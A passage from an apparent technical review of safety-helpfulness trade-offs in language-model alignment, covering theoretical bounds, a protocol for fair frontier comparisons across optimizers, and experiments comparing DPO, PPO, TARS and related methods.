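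### Why comparisons need equal budgets

In Young's formula, doubling the budget B doubles every distance on the frontier. At 120°, the safety gain with capability unchanged rises from 0.87 to 1.73, even though the angle, and therefore the conflict between safety and capability, stays the same. A larger budget pushes the frontier outward at every angle except 180°, where the frontier is a straight line and only gets longer.

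An optimizer that drifts further from the reference model can therefore seem to have reduced a conflict when it has only used a larger KL budget. To rule this out, researchers can compare runs at equal KL divergence or compare the shapes of the curves. If all the runs in a sweep have the same budget, dividing the safety gain at unchanged capability by the greatest safety gain in the sweep gives sin α, regardless of B or the units of the safety score. Because sin α is the same at 60° and 120°, researchers also need to check whether the safest model gained or lost capability.

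### Contradictory training data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, trace the trade-off to the data. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a safe model for a new task but may not have the original safety data. The developer uses substitute safety data and minimizes

task loss + λ · loss on the substitute data,

where the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answers. The theory bounds how far the model ends up above the lowest possible loss on the task and on the original safety data.

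The bound on the safety gap has one term that shrinks as 1/λ and others that grow as the substitute prompts and answers become less like the originals. Closer substitutes therefore give a better guarantee at the same λ. The capability gap is at most

λ · Σ D(x) · KL(μ_safe(x) ‖ μ_task(x)).

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. Chen and colleagues call this context overlap. D(x) is the fraction of the substitute safety data that uses prompt x, and the KL divergence measures how much the two datasets' answers to it differ. If shared prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, the divergence for each is 2, and λ is 0.5, the capability gap is at most 0.1. If there are no shared prompts, the bound is zero, so a model with enough capacity can learn the task perfectly and still satisfy the safety data.

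Both results are upper bounds on the losses, despite the word "fundamental" in the title, so they don't prove that losses must occur. A loss is unavoidable where the datasets pair the same prompt with different answers, such as a refusal and a full answer to the car-thief question. Rewriting both answers as the safe overview would remove that contradiction but also change the objective.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. They then fine-tuned it with five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. Substitute data preserved the original behaviour better when GPT-4 wrote the answers than when an older model answered the same prompts. A coding dataset, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, led to the smallest capability gap.

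The experiments agree with the theory, but they don't test it closely. They used Orca in place of safety data, so the measured "safety" was the fit to ordinary instructions rather than the refusal of harmful requests. In the theorem, datasets overlap only if they share identical prompts, while the experiments relied on similarity of subject. Training a real model on one prompt also changes its behaviour on similar prompts, so two datasets could interfere even if they had no prompt in common.

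Chen and colleagues also analyze a method that needs no safety data and keeps the model's parameters within a fixed distance of the safe model. The bound on the safety gap grows with that distance and with how sensitive the safety loss is to parameter changes. Their bound on the capability gap implies an improvement at any distance, which can't be right for very small distances, since a model that isn't allowed to change can't improve. In their experiments, this method kept the safety gap small, but the model learned less of the new task than it did with the substitute-data method.

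Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that poor choices of fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, often caused safety problems that people had blamed on an inherent trade-off.

### Telling hazardous requests from harmless ones

*Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to two kinds of request and two responses. Reliability R is the probability that the model answers a harmless request, and safety S is the probability that it refuses a hazardous one.

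The model decides on the basis of its internal state. Suppose no state is more than eᵃ times as likely after a harmless request as after a hazardous one. The model then can't answer harmless requests more than eᵃ times as often as hazardous ones, so R ≤ eᵃ(1 − S). If no state is more than eᵇ times as likely the other way round, S ≤ eᵇ(1 − R). Multiplying these inequalities and taking logarithms gives

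log(R/(1 − R)) + log(S/(1 − S)) ≤ a + b.

Yi and colleagues write K_h for the smallest possible value of a + b. If K_h is 4, a model that does equally well on both kinds of request can be right at most 88% of the time. A model that answers 95% of harmless requests can refuse at most about 74% of hazardous ones. No choice of when to refuse can overcome this limit, because the internal state lacks the necessary information.

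The sum on the left is a model's hazard discrimination capacity, K, and the difference between the same two logarithms is its general tendency to answer. K determines the curve, and the tendency to answer determines where the model falls on it. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) introduced this relation. Any pair of rates R and S corresponds to some pair of these quantities, so the equations alone predict nothing. The testable claim is that K stays constant when only the refusal threshold changes.

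Yi and colleagues checked this with points read from two published charts. In a Llama 3 8B model with an adjustable refusal threshold, K stayed between 3.2 and 3.8 while the share of harmless requests answered rose from 37% to 92%. In a medical-consent system built on GPT-4o-mini, K ranged from 3.4 to 5.2. Those values correspond to 84% and 93% accuracy when the two error rates are equal, so K was only roughly constant. The second chart used 36 legitimate questions, and this small sample may explain some of the variation.

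*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) provides independent support using signal detection theory, which makes the same split but replaces the logarithms with a function based on the normal distribution. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight types of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in willingness to refuse that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Differences between models explained 91% of the latter. System prompts therefore mostly moved models along their curves. The evidence is weaker for the three proprietary models, which they tested on only 28–30 requests each.

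The general bound may barely constrain a real network, because K_h is infinite if even one internal state occurs only after hazardous requests. A large network can give almost every prompt its own state, so the bound matters most when harmless and malicious users send the same text. If a car owner and a thief send the same question word for word, their requests produce the same states, K_h is zero, and R + S can't exceed 1. This gives the one-for-one tradeoff line between answering and refusing. The limit doesn't apply to the safe overview, because the theory covers only full answers and refusals.

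### What an experimenter could change

| Theory | Sets the position on the frontier | Can move the frontier | Outside the experimenter's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Division of the budget between safety and capability | Budget B, width d, number of incidental capabilities m′ | Intrinsic overlap τ₀ |
| Chen and colleagues | Penalty λ, or the allowed distance from the safe model | Similarity of the substitute safety data, prompt overlap, agreement between target answers | Original safety data, if its owner hasn't released it |
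| Yi and colleagues | Refusal threshold or system prompt | Network size, internal representations, choice of teacher model | Identical requests from harmless and malicious users |

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the responses of a larger one (the teacher). In Yi and colleagues' theoretical model, a teacher with a high K can raise the student's K. They also find that K can grow with the number of hidden units, but only if the connections between units have the right signs on average.

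Width and network size fit the diagnostic rule best because an experimenter can change them while keeping the objective fixed. Replacing the safety data with data that records the original judgements more accurately also fits, as a change in data quality. Rewriting contradictory answers or loosening the KL penalty, however, changes the objective. Telling the model more about the user could help it distinguish the car owner from the thief, but this changes the requests, so the old and new frontiers would come from different tests.

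## How to design a fair comparison of frontiers

Suppose one team trains a model with PPO, another trains the same base model with DPO, and the DPO model scores higher on both safety and helpfulness. DPO may be the better optimizer, but the DPO team may also have tried more learning rates, let its model drift further from the reference model, or published the best of twenty runs. A fair comparison rules out these other explanations by tracing a whole frontier for each optimizer and keeping everything else the same.

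### A warning from multi-task learning

Research on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, shows how easily unequal tuning can be mistaken for a better optimizer. The tasks compete for the network's capacity, and the simplest way to balance them is to minimize a weighted sum of their losses. Researchers have proposed many specialized optimizers that rebalance the tasks during training, and have often claimed that these outperform the weighted sum.

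In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared five specialized multi-task optimizers with training on a weighted sum of the two tasks' losses. The tasks were translation from English into French and into Chinese. To trace the weighted sum's frontier, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine weights and six learning rates. None of the specialized optimizers got beyond this frontier. They reached different points on it, so their ranking depended on how much each language counted in the evaluation. For example, MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the evaluation, but lost to both when the languages counted equally.

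Extra compute improved the frontier when it was used to train a larger model. Many specialized optimizers compute a separate gradient for each task, which slowed the training of a 120-million-parameter model from about 12 steps per second to 5. With a plain weighted sum of the task losses, a 187-million-parameter model could be trained at about the slower speed, and its frontier was better for both languages.

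Xin and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned baselines explain many of the gains in earlier papers. They simulated the common practice of trying only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The best result varied with where the three values started, and the standard deviation of this variation was six to seven times the standard deviation between random seeds. If seeds typically change a score by half a point, the choice of learning rates can change it by three points or more, and repeating the runs with new seeds won't reveal this.

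*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. With standard techniques against overfitting and instability, a plain sum of losses matched the specialized optimizers on image recognition and simulated robot tasks. Earlier papers had reported an advantage for PCGrad on the robot tasks. Learning 50 of those tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the specialized optimizers. However, one of the image comparisons used only three runs per method, so its overlapping confidence intervals could hide a modest difference.

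Neither study trained language models on human preferences, so PPO, DPO and constrained RL may not share a frontier even though these optimizers did. The lesson is that the baseline needs as much tuning as the method expected to beat it.

Even a well-tuned weighted sum can miss part of a frontier. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved this for two-layer linear networks in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. With at least as many hidden units as tasks, a network can reach its best performance on every task at once, so the frontier is a single point. With fewer, there are trade-offs between tasks, and some balanced solutions on the frontier may not be optimal for any choice of weights. In a test with three robot-arm tasks and one hidden unit, 100,000 random weightings mostly produced models that favoured one or two tasks, while MGDA found balanced ones.

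In a linear network with one hidden unit, weighted sums can reach the whole frontier if flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions leaves no two tasks negatively correlated. With two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough, so weighted sums can miss part of the frontier only when there are at least three tasks. A safety–helpfulness frontier has only two scores, but it may still have dents in nonlinear networks. Hu and colleagues fill these dents by choosing at random between two trained networks.

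### The protocol

An arm is the set of all runs that share an optimizer, a compute budget and a version of the data. Each arm produces one frontier. A comparison between two arms is fair if they differ in only one of these three factors. The following steps are meant to ensure this.

1. Start every run from the same reference model.
2. Split the prompts into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests.
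3. Train one safety and one helpfulness reward model on each version of the data, and use them for every optimizer.
4. Sweep the safety weight and the drift penalty within every arm.
5. Give every arm the same number of tuning trials, and choose settings and checkpoints on the validation prompts.
6. Match the arms on KL divergence, training compute or number of samples, and state which.
7. Score the test responses with judges that played no part in training, and report over-refusal separately.
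8. Repeat every setting with several random seeds.

Without the sweep in step 4, RLHF and DPO each produce only a single operating point, as Overman and Bayati (2025) point out in *Conformal Arbitrage*.

### Giving every arm the same objective

Reward models have arbitrary scales, so equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes methods that pick the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards, and shows that each reward's influence is its weight times its spread across the candidates. If safety rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and helpfulness rewards have one of 0.5, equal weights give safety four times the influence. Equal influence would require weights of 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness.

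Rescaling the rewards changes which weight produces each trade-off, though not which trade-offs a sweep can reach, so evenly spaced weights may put most of the points near one end of the frontier. Experimenters can avoid this by dividing each reward by its standard deviation over the reference model's responses, computed once per reward model. Karmakar and colleagues normalize within each batch of candidates, which suits their method, but doing so in PPO would make the objective vary from batch to batch.

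DPO has no explicit safety weight. If people simply chose the response they preferred overall, their choices already contain some balance between safety and helpfulness, and every DPO run on those labels inherits it. To sweep the weight, experimenters can relabel the pairs with the two reward models. Suppose response A beats response B by 1 on safety but loses by 0.5 on helpfulness. With safety weight w, A's overall advantage is

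d = w − 0.5(1 − w),

which is positive only if w is above one third. The same pair therefore needs different labels at different weights. The winner should also be random, with A winning with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), since one-sided labels can make DPO overshoot the optimum it shares with PPO.

Constrained RL uses a safety limit instead of a weight. If the experimenters set five limits at the safety levels PPO reached with its five weights, the two sweeps will cover the same safety range.

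### Matching drift and compute

Runs with the same drift penalty τ can drift from the reference model by different amounts. For small shifts, the KL divergence between the optimum and the reference model is about Var(r)/(2τ²), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the reference model's responses. If the rescaled safety and helpfulness rewards each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, their equally weighted average has a variance of only 0.25. At the same τ, the balanced run therefore uses a quarter of the KL divergence of a run trained on one reward. If it were allowed the same divergence, its gains on both scores would double. A sweep over the reward weight w at a single τ can therefore make a trade-off look harsher than it is.

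Rafailov and colleagues accounted for drift by plotting reward against KL divergence. They did 22 training runs, mostly with different settings for how far the model could drift, and evaluated each run every 100 steps. They also ran PPO on the true reward, to separate the effect of PPO from that of an imperfect reward model. To compare safety and helpfulness, one can group models with similar KL divergence and draw a frontier for each group.

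Best-of-n is harder to match because n sets both its compute and its drift. If a trained model is matched to the usual upper bound on best-of-n's KL divergence, it may have drifted further than best-of-n did, which favours the trained model.

Compute is also hard to match, because best-of-n uses its extra compute when generating answers, while PPO uses it in training. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about two operations per parameter to generate or score a token and six to train on one. Suppose the language model, the reference model, the two reward models and PPO's value network, which predicts future reward, are all the same size. PPO then needs about 20 operations per parameter for each token of a training response: two to generate it, two for the reference model, four for the reward models and 12 to train the language model and value network. Best-of-64 needs six operations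 per parameter to generate and score each token, or 384 across the 64 responses it samples for each answer. A PPO run on 20,000 responses therefore uses about as much compute as 1,000 answers with best-of-64. Best-of-64 would use less compute than that PPO run in an experiment with 500 test prompts, but far more in a product with millions of users.

### A worked grid

| Factor | Values | Number |
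|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Best-of-n, PPO, DPO, constrained RL | 4 |
| Safety weight | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 (limits in constrained RL) | 5 |
| Budget | A quarter, one and four times the standard training compute (n = 4, 16, 64 in best-of-n) | 3 |
| Data | Original labels, cleaned labels | 2 |
| Seed | Three random seeds | 3 |

The grid has 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 360 settings, which form 24 arms of 15 each. Best-of-n accounts for 90 of these settings and needs no language-model training, so the grid requires 270 training runs.

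The 90 best-of-n settings can all share one pool of responses. For each of 1,000 test prompts, the reference model generates 64 responses with each of three seeds, or 192,000 in total. Each of the four reward models scores every response once. Changing the weight, the data version or n then changes only which response is selected.

The training runs take far more compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B with PPO at 11 weightings of harmlessness against helpfulness, which took about 102 GPU hours, or 9.3 per run. If 9.3 GPU hours is the standard budget per run and the other optimizers need the same compute, the 270 runs would take about 4,400 GPU hours.

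This figure excludes two parts of the protocol. Testing two more values of τ with one seed would take another 180 runs. Trying six learning rates in each of the 18 trained arms, at the middle weight and with one seed, would take up to 108 more. Experimenters with a smaller budget can drop factors and keep the sweep. Comparing only PPO and DPO, with one budget and one dataset, takes 30 runs before tuning.

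Lee and colleagues traced a frontier with less compute by using PPO to train a single model to follow the weighting stated in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Training took about 9 GPU hours. The model matched or exceeded the 11 separate PPO models, each trained for only one weighting. A separate model fully trained on the same objective should do at least as well at its own weighting, so the separate models may have been undertrained. The single model may also have drifted further from its starting model.

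Cleaning usually removes some examples, so the control for the cleaned dataset should be the original dataset with the same number of examples removed at random. Otherwise the two versions differ in size as well as quality. The test judges must also stay the same, because a judge trained on the cleaned labels would favour models trained on those labels.

### Reading the grid

Before drawing a frontier, experimenters should average each setting's results over its seeds. They can then compute the frontier's hypervolume, as *UniARM* (2026) does for helpfulness and harmlessness. Hypervolume is useful when the swept settings have no common scale. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), which trades the accuracy of small networks against their size, uses it because the penalty terms differ between conditions. PPO's weights and constrained RL's limits also lack a common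 scale.

The result depends on the reference point, because a point closer to the models' scores favors balanced models over extreme ones. Suppose one arm produces a single model that scores 80 for safety and 70 for helpfulness, and another produces two models, one scoring 95 and 45 and the other 55 and 85. Measured from zero on both scores, the first arm covers an area of 5,600 and the second 6,475. Measured from 50 for safety and 40 for helpfulness, the first covers 900 and the second only 425.

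Experimenters should fix the hypervolume reference point before they see the results and use it for every arm. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a study of early warnings for failing AI agents, uses the worst possible pair of scores, which doesn't depend on the methods under comparison. *APEX* (2026), on image generation, uses the base model's scores in one comparison so that hypervolume reflects the gain from training. It first rescales the scores to a common range, which is necessary if one is a percentage and the other an unbounded reward.

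Safety at a fixed helpfulness is easier to interpret. In the earlier table of invented models, B scored 88 for safety and 62 for helpfulness, and D scored 70 and 75. A system that sends 77% of requests to B and 23% to D would average 83.8 for safety and 65 for helpfulness. The sixth model scored 88 for safety and 70 for helpfulness, and a mixture of it and A would reach 89.2 for safety at the same average helpfulness of 65. Adding the sixth model therefore raises the frontier at that point by about five points of safety.

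Mixtures also reveal gains that come only from a denser sweep. The earlier model with 79 and 69 is only 0.7 points safer than an equally helpful mixture of B and D. Overman and Bayati use random routing between two models as a baseline for the same reason. The calculation is valid only if both scores are averages over all responses. It fails if helpfulness is averaged over only the safe responses, because the two models may produce different numbers of safe responses.

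To see whether a difference could be due to chance, experimenters can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many test prompts as there are in the test set, with replacement, and use the same draw for both arms.
2. Draw three seeds with replacement in each arm.
3. Recompute both frontiers and the difference in hypervolume, or in safety at the chosen helpfulness.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

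Resampling only the prompts would show whether these particular models differ, but not whether the optimizers would differ again in new runs. Three seeds are a bare minimum, since one resample in nine contains the same seed three times and the confidence interval tends to be too narrow. Lee and colleagues used five seeds, and *EvoPref* (2026), a comparison of alignment methods, used 30.

The full grid allows 72 comparisons between arms that differ in one factor: 36 between optimizers, 24 between budgets and 12 between data versions. If no factor had any effect, about four of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. Experimenters should name a few main comparisons in advance or correct for the number of tests, as *EvoPref* does.

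### False gains and hidden ones

An arm with more runs tends to look better because a frontier keeps only the best runs. Suppose two arms are equally good and each run's score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one arm has 20 runs and the other has five, the best of the 20 will beat the best of the five by about 1.4 points on average. Giving each arm the same number of runs prevents this. Choosing the best runs on validation prompts and scoring them on test prompts also removes the part of the luck that comes from the prompts.

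A gain may also come from over-optimizing the training reward. Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. Their method stayed ahead, but the scores of one competitor, Rewards-in-Context, collapsed after being high on the original reward models.

If the safety and helpfulness scores overlap, a model that only switches to refusals can appear to improve. The earlier model answered 60 of 100 requests safely and 40 unsafely. If it refuses those 40 instead, its safety rises from 0.60 to 1.00 and its average helpfulness falls from 0.88 to 0.48. But if the helpfulness score already counts unsafe answers as zero, it is 0.48 before and after, so the new model dominates the old one. Reporting plain helpfulness as well would show the loss. A helpfulness judge that rewards dangerous detail can create the opposite problem, because the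 two scores then conflict by design.

Two scores may also be almost unrelated. In a summarization task, Lee and colleagues found that the reward models for brevity and faithfulness scored responses almost independently, which left little trade-off to trace. Scoring one fixed set of responses with both judges before training would reveal either problem.

Benchmarks near their ceiling hide real differences. If every arm scores between 98% and 99% for safety, the frontiers differ almost entirely in helpfulness. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a 98.5% score is about 0.4 points, so even halving the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1% may not show up clearly. In this case, harder prompts help more than extra seeds.

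A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a movement of the frontier. One check is to add a deliberately weakened arm, such as PPO stopped after a tenth of its training, and see whether the analysis detects the worse frontier. The report should also give the largest outward movement that the interval allows, because "no more than two points of safety at a helpfulness of 65" is much more useful than "no significant difference".

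### What each outcome licenses

The table applies when the objective, tests and drift are the same in both arms and the movement also appears with the held-out judges.

| Outcome | What one may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Only a change of optimizer moves the frontier outward | The weaker optimizer caused part of its trade-off | Whether it failed to converge or never encountered the better responses |
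| Only more compute moves it | Part of the trade-off at the smaller budget came from too little training or sampling | Whether a still larger budget would move it further |
| Only cleaner data move it | Label errors caused part of the trade-off, if the new labels record the same judgements | Whether the cleaning also changed the objective |
| The optimizers differ, but the gap closes as compute grows | The weaker optimizer is slower, and its extra trade-off is an artifact of the small budget | Whether both have reached the limit or share an obstacle |
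| Several changes each move it | The old trade-off had more than one avoidable cause, or one cause that several changes can remove | How much each contributes, since the gains may overlap |
| The frontiers cross | Each arm is better over part of the range | Which to prefer, until someone chooses a balance of safety and helpfulness |
| Nothing moves it, with narrow intervals and room to improve on both tests | These changes have little effect, and a genuine conflict is more likely | Whether a shared base model, reward model or lack of good partial answers holds every arm back |
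| Nothing moves it, with wide intervals or a test at its ceiling | Almost nothing | Whether a better experiment would detect a movement |

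## Experiments that change only the training algorithm

Researchers have most often tested whether the algorithm matters by training the same model once with DPO and once with PPO. DPO did better in the first experiments, but PPO did better in larger ones a year later. Few of these experiments traced a safety–helpfulness frontier, and most changed something besides the algorithm.

### The dispute between DPO and PPO

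The 2023 paper that introduced DPO compared it with PPO on a simple task, continuing the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, and the reference model was a version of GPT-2 Large. The paper's plot of reward against KL divergence covers 22 runs, in which PPO's target KL ranged from 3 to 12 and DPO's penalty from 0.05 to 5. DPO's frontier dominated PPO's, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward.

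PPO optimized the true reward in that last comparison, so the optimum of its objective has the highest reward possible at that KL divergence. If DPO earned more reward at the same divergence, PPO must have stopped short of its optimum, so at least part of the gap came from weak optimization.

The paper's dialogue experiment had no working PPO model. The researchers tried a public one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat base Pythia-2.8B, the model they started from when training with DPO. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. How DPO would compare with a well-tuned PPO on a larger task remained open.

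Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. They trained it on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. Both algorithms used the same comparisons, at most 60,908 per dataset, and PPO drew its prompts from the same dataset. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Averaged over all six categories, PPO scored 0.7 points higher.

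The safety gain comes entirely from one dataset. Before preference training, the model scored 91.8 for safety and 44.2 for instruction following, the category closest to helpfulness. Afterwards it scored as follows:

| Preference data | DPO safety | DPO instruction following | PPO safety | PPO instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 46.7 | 92.6 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 50.8 | 79.4 | 49.7 |
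| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 46.6 | 92.8 | 47.0 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 48.4 | 92.6 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 52.8 | 91.8 | 54.4 |

PPO dominates DPO on StackExchange, DPO dominates PPO on Nectar, and neither dominates on the other three datasets. Excluding Chatbot Arena from the average, PPO's safety score is 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers choose between chatbots' answers, made both the DPO and PPO models much less safe. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The DPO model lost 24.5 points on safety and gained 6.6 on instruction following, while the PPO model lost 12.4 and gained 5.5. A system that sent 83% of requests to the DPO model and the rest to the original model would follow instructions about as well as the PPO model but score about 71 on safety, eight points lower.

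The difference is large, but it is based on a single point per algorithm. The PPO model may have drifted less from the original, in which case DPO with a stronger KL penalty might have reached the same scores. The objectives also differed, even though the data was identical, because PPO maximized the score of a separate reward model. One of the two safety tests, XSTest, also penalizes over-refusal, so the safety score partly measures helpfulness.

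Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a clearer advantage for PPO on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. They trained Llama 2 7B and scored its responses with a reward model that had played no part in training:

| Method | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
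| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. Both tests combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgement, so they can't be used to tell whether PPO was safer, more helpful or both.

Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's best results to three implementation details: rescaling the estimates of how much better a response was than expected, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the model being trained. On HH-RLHF, the three together raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and PPO beat DPO even without them. The moving reference model, which changes the objective, accounted for 0.002 of the gain.

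The same details mattered far more in programming. On the easiest problems of the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% within five attempts before PPO, 18.0% after plain PPO, and 44.4% after PPO with all three details. Testing only plain PPO would have suggested that reinforcement learning damages programming ability.

### Why DPO may fall behind

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO's loss, which doesn't penalize a model for giving responses that are absent from the preference data. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss is minimized whenever the second response has zero probability, so a model that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO can't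 learn to give the third response, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

They prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes DPO's loss, but that some minimizers of DPO's loss are solutions PPO can't reach. This is the coverage problem from the theory of DPO. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of a response missing from its data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO samples from the current model during training, so the KL penalty applies to such responses as soon as they appear.

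If this explanation is right, DPO should improve when it trains on the model's own responses. In iterative DPO, the model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap in gold reward between DPO and PPO.

Results on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, fit the explanation less well, because fresh responses made DPO safer but not more helpful. With Llama 2 7B, iterative DPO gave safe responses 99.9% of the time, compared with 95.8% for ordinary DPO and 99.5% for PPO. Its helpfulness relative to the officially released SafeRLHF model was −2.96, slightly below ordinary DPO's −2.86 and far below PPO's +1.69.

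However, the SafeRLHF comparison didn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm. The scores for ordinary DPO match those of a run on filtered data, and the scores for PPO match those of a run from a different starting model.

### Frontiers of safety against refusal

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) traced a frontier for each of four training methods in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. Their method, TARS, trains a model to reason about a request before answering. It uses GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt and so needs no value network.

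The experiments started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was first trained briefly to imitate about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had written for harmful prompts. The main training used 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was high if a moderation classifier found little harm in the answer. On harmless prompts, a general preference model scored how well the answer completed the task. Raising the harmful share therefore gave safety more weight.

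The other three methods used the same five mixes of prompts and about the same amount of training compute:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitated eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt.
- DPO trained on four pairs per prompt, formed by ranking eight responses with the reward. The variant they used also imitates the better response.
- RL without reasoning used the same reward and algorithm as TARS, but the model answered immediately.

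The safety score was the share of attacks the model resisted, averaged over four jailbreak methods and based on 400 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The other axis was the share of XSTest's harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that the model didn't refuse. This measures only part of helpfulness, since a useless answer counts as much as a good one.

TARS had the best frontier. RL without reasoning did better than SFT, even though the SFT models reasoned. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the safety of the SFT and DPO models. Kim and colleagues report that SFT easily overfitted to its training prompts and that other training settings didn't solve the problem.

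The gap between TARS and SFT depended on the attack. When half the training prompts were harmful, TARS resisted about 90% of GCG attacks, which use the model's internals to find a string of characters that triggers a harmful answer, and SFT resisted about 82%. The gap was much larger under PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Among responses with complete reasoning, which were nearly all of them, 94% resisted the attack with TARS and 73% with SFT. SFT was safer than RL without reasoning under GCG but less safe under PAIR, so a different selection of attacks could reverse their order.

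Another method did better on both scores with the same base model and prompts, which is evidence that part of the trade-off under SFT and DPO was an artifact. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm alone, because the runs also differed in other ways. SFT trained the model to imitate another model's outputs, with no reward to maximize. RL without reasoning started from a model trained to imitate only answers, so its reference model was different. The experiment also matched compute but not KL divergence.

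Kim and colleagues also found that training the starting model longer and at a higher learning rate before RL made the frontier narrower and worse, even with the same algorithm and reward. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's responses. When a model consistently responds in one way, RL has fewer good alternatives to find, as we would expect from the toy example with the rare partial answer.

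Changing the reward had less effect. Using the general preference model for harmful prompts as well gave results close to the same frontier, but over a shorter stretch of it. In the extreme case, training on harmful prompts alone, the model's responses became much shorter and it declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football.

### Two on-policy algorithms with the same objective

In the TARS experiment, RL learned from the model's current responses, while SFT and DPO learned from responses collected beforehand. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by comparing PPO with KLQ, another on-policy algorithm.

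PPO makes a token more probable if it led to a better result than expected. KLQ trains the model to predict the result, meaning the reward still to come minus the KL penalty. For a token a after a text s, the prediction is

Q(s, a) = τ log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) + V(s),

where V(s) is an estimate of how well things will turn out from s onwards. The model's own probabilities are part of the formula, so correcting a wrong prediction also changes the model. DPO relies on a similar identity for whole responses.

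Brown and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on summarization and on HH-RLHF dialogue. Each run used 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four A100 processors, and the algorithms took almost the same time. They varied the penalty τ and plotted the final reward against KL divergence. The two curves were nearly the same on both tasks, and most of the differences looked like noise.

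Of these experiments, this one comes closest to holding the objective fixed. Both algorithms had the same reference model, reward model, range of penalties and compute. But the frontiers plot reward against KL, and the dialogue reward model scored only helpfulness, so the result is not direct evidence about safety. The two algorithms are also closely related: Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. A tie between them is therefore less informative than a tie between less similar on-policy algorithms would be.

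Although the frontiers were similar, GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty tested. It judged only 32 prompts per penalty, with each pair of responses shown in both orders, so the size of the preference is very uncertain. If the preference is real, the responses differ in a way that affected the judge's choices but not the reward model's scores.

### Stored and fresh responses from the same model

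A model's earlier responses may still differ from those it would write now. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this difference in five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The off-policy baseline was ThinkSafe, an existing method. The model answers harmful prompts under an instruction that steers it towards refusing, and a safety classifier discards the unsafe answers. The model then learns to imitate the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. For harmless prompts, it learns to imitate its ordinary answers.

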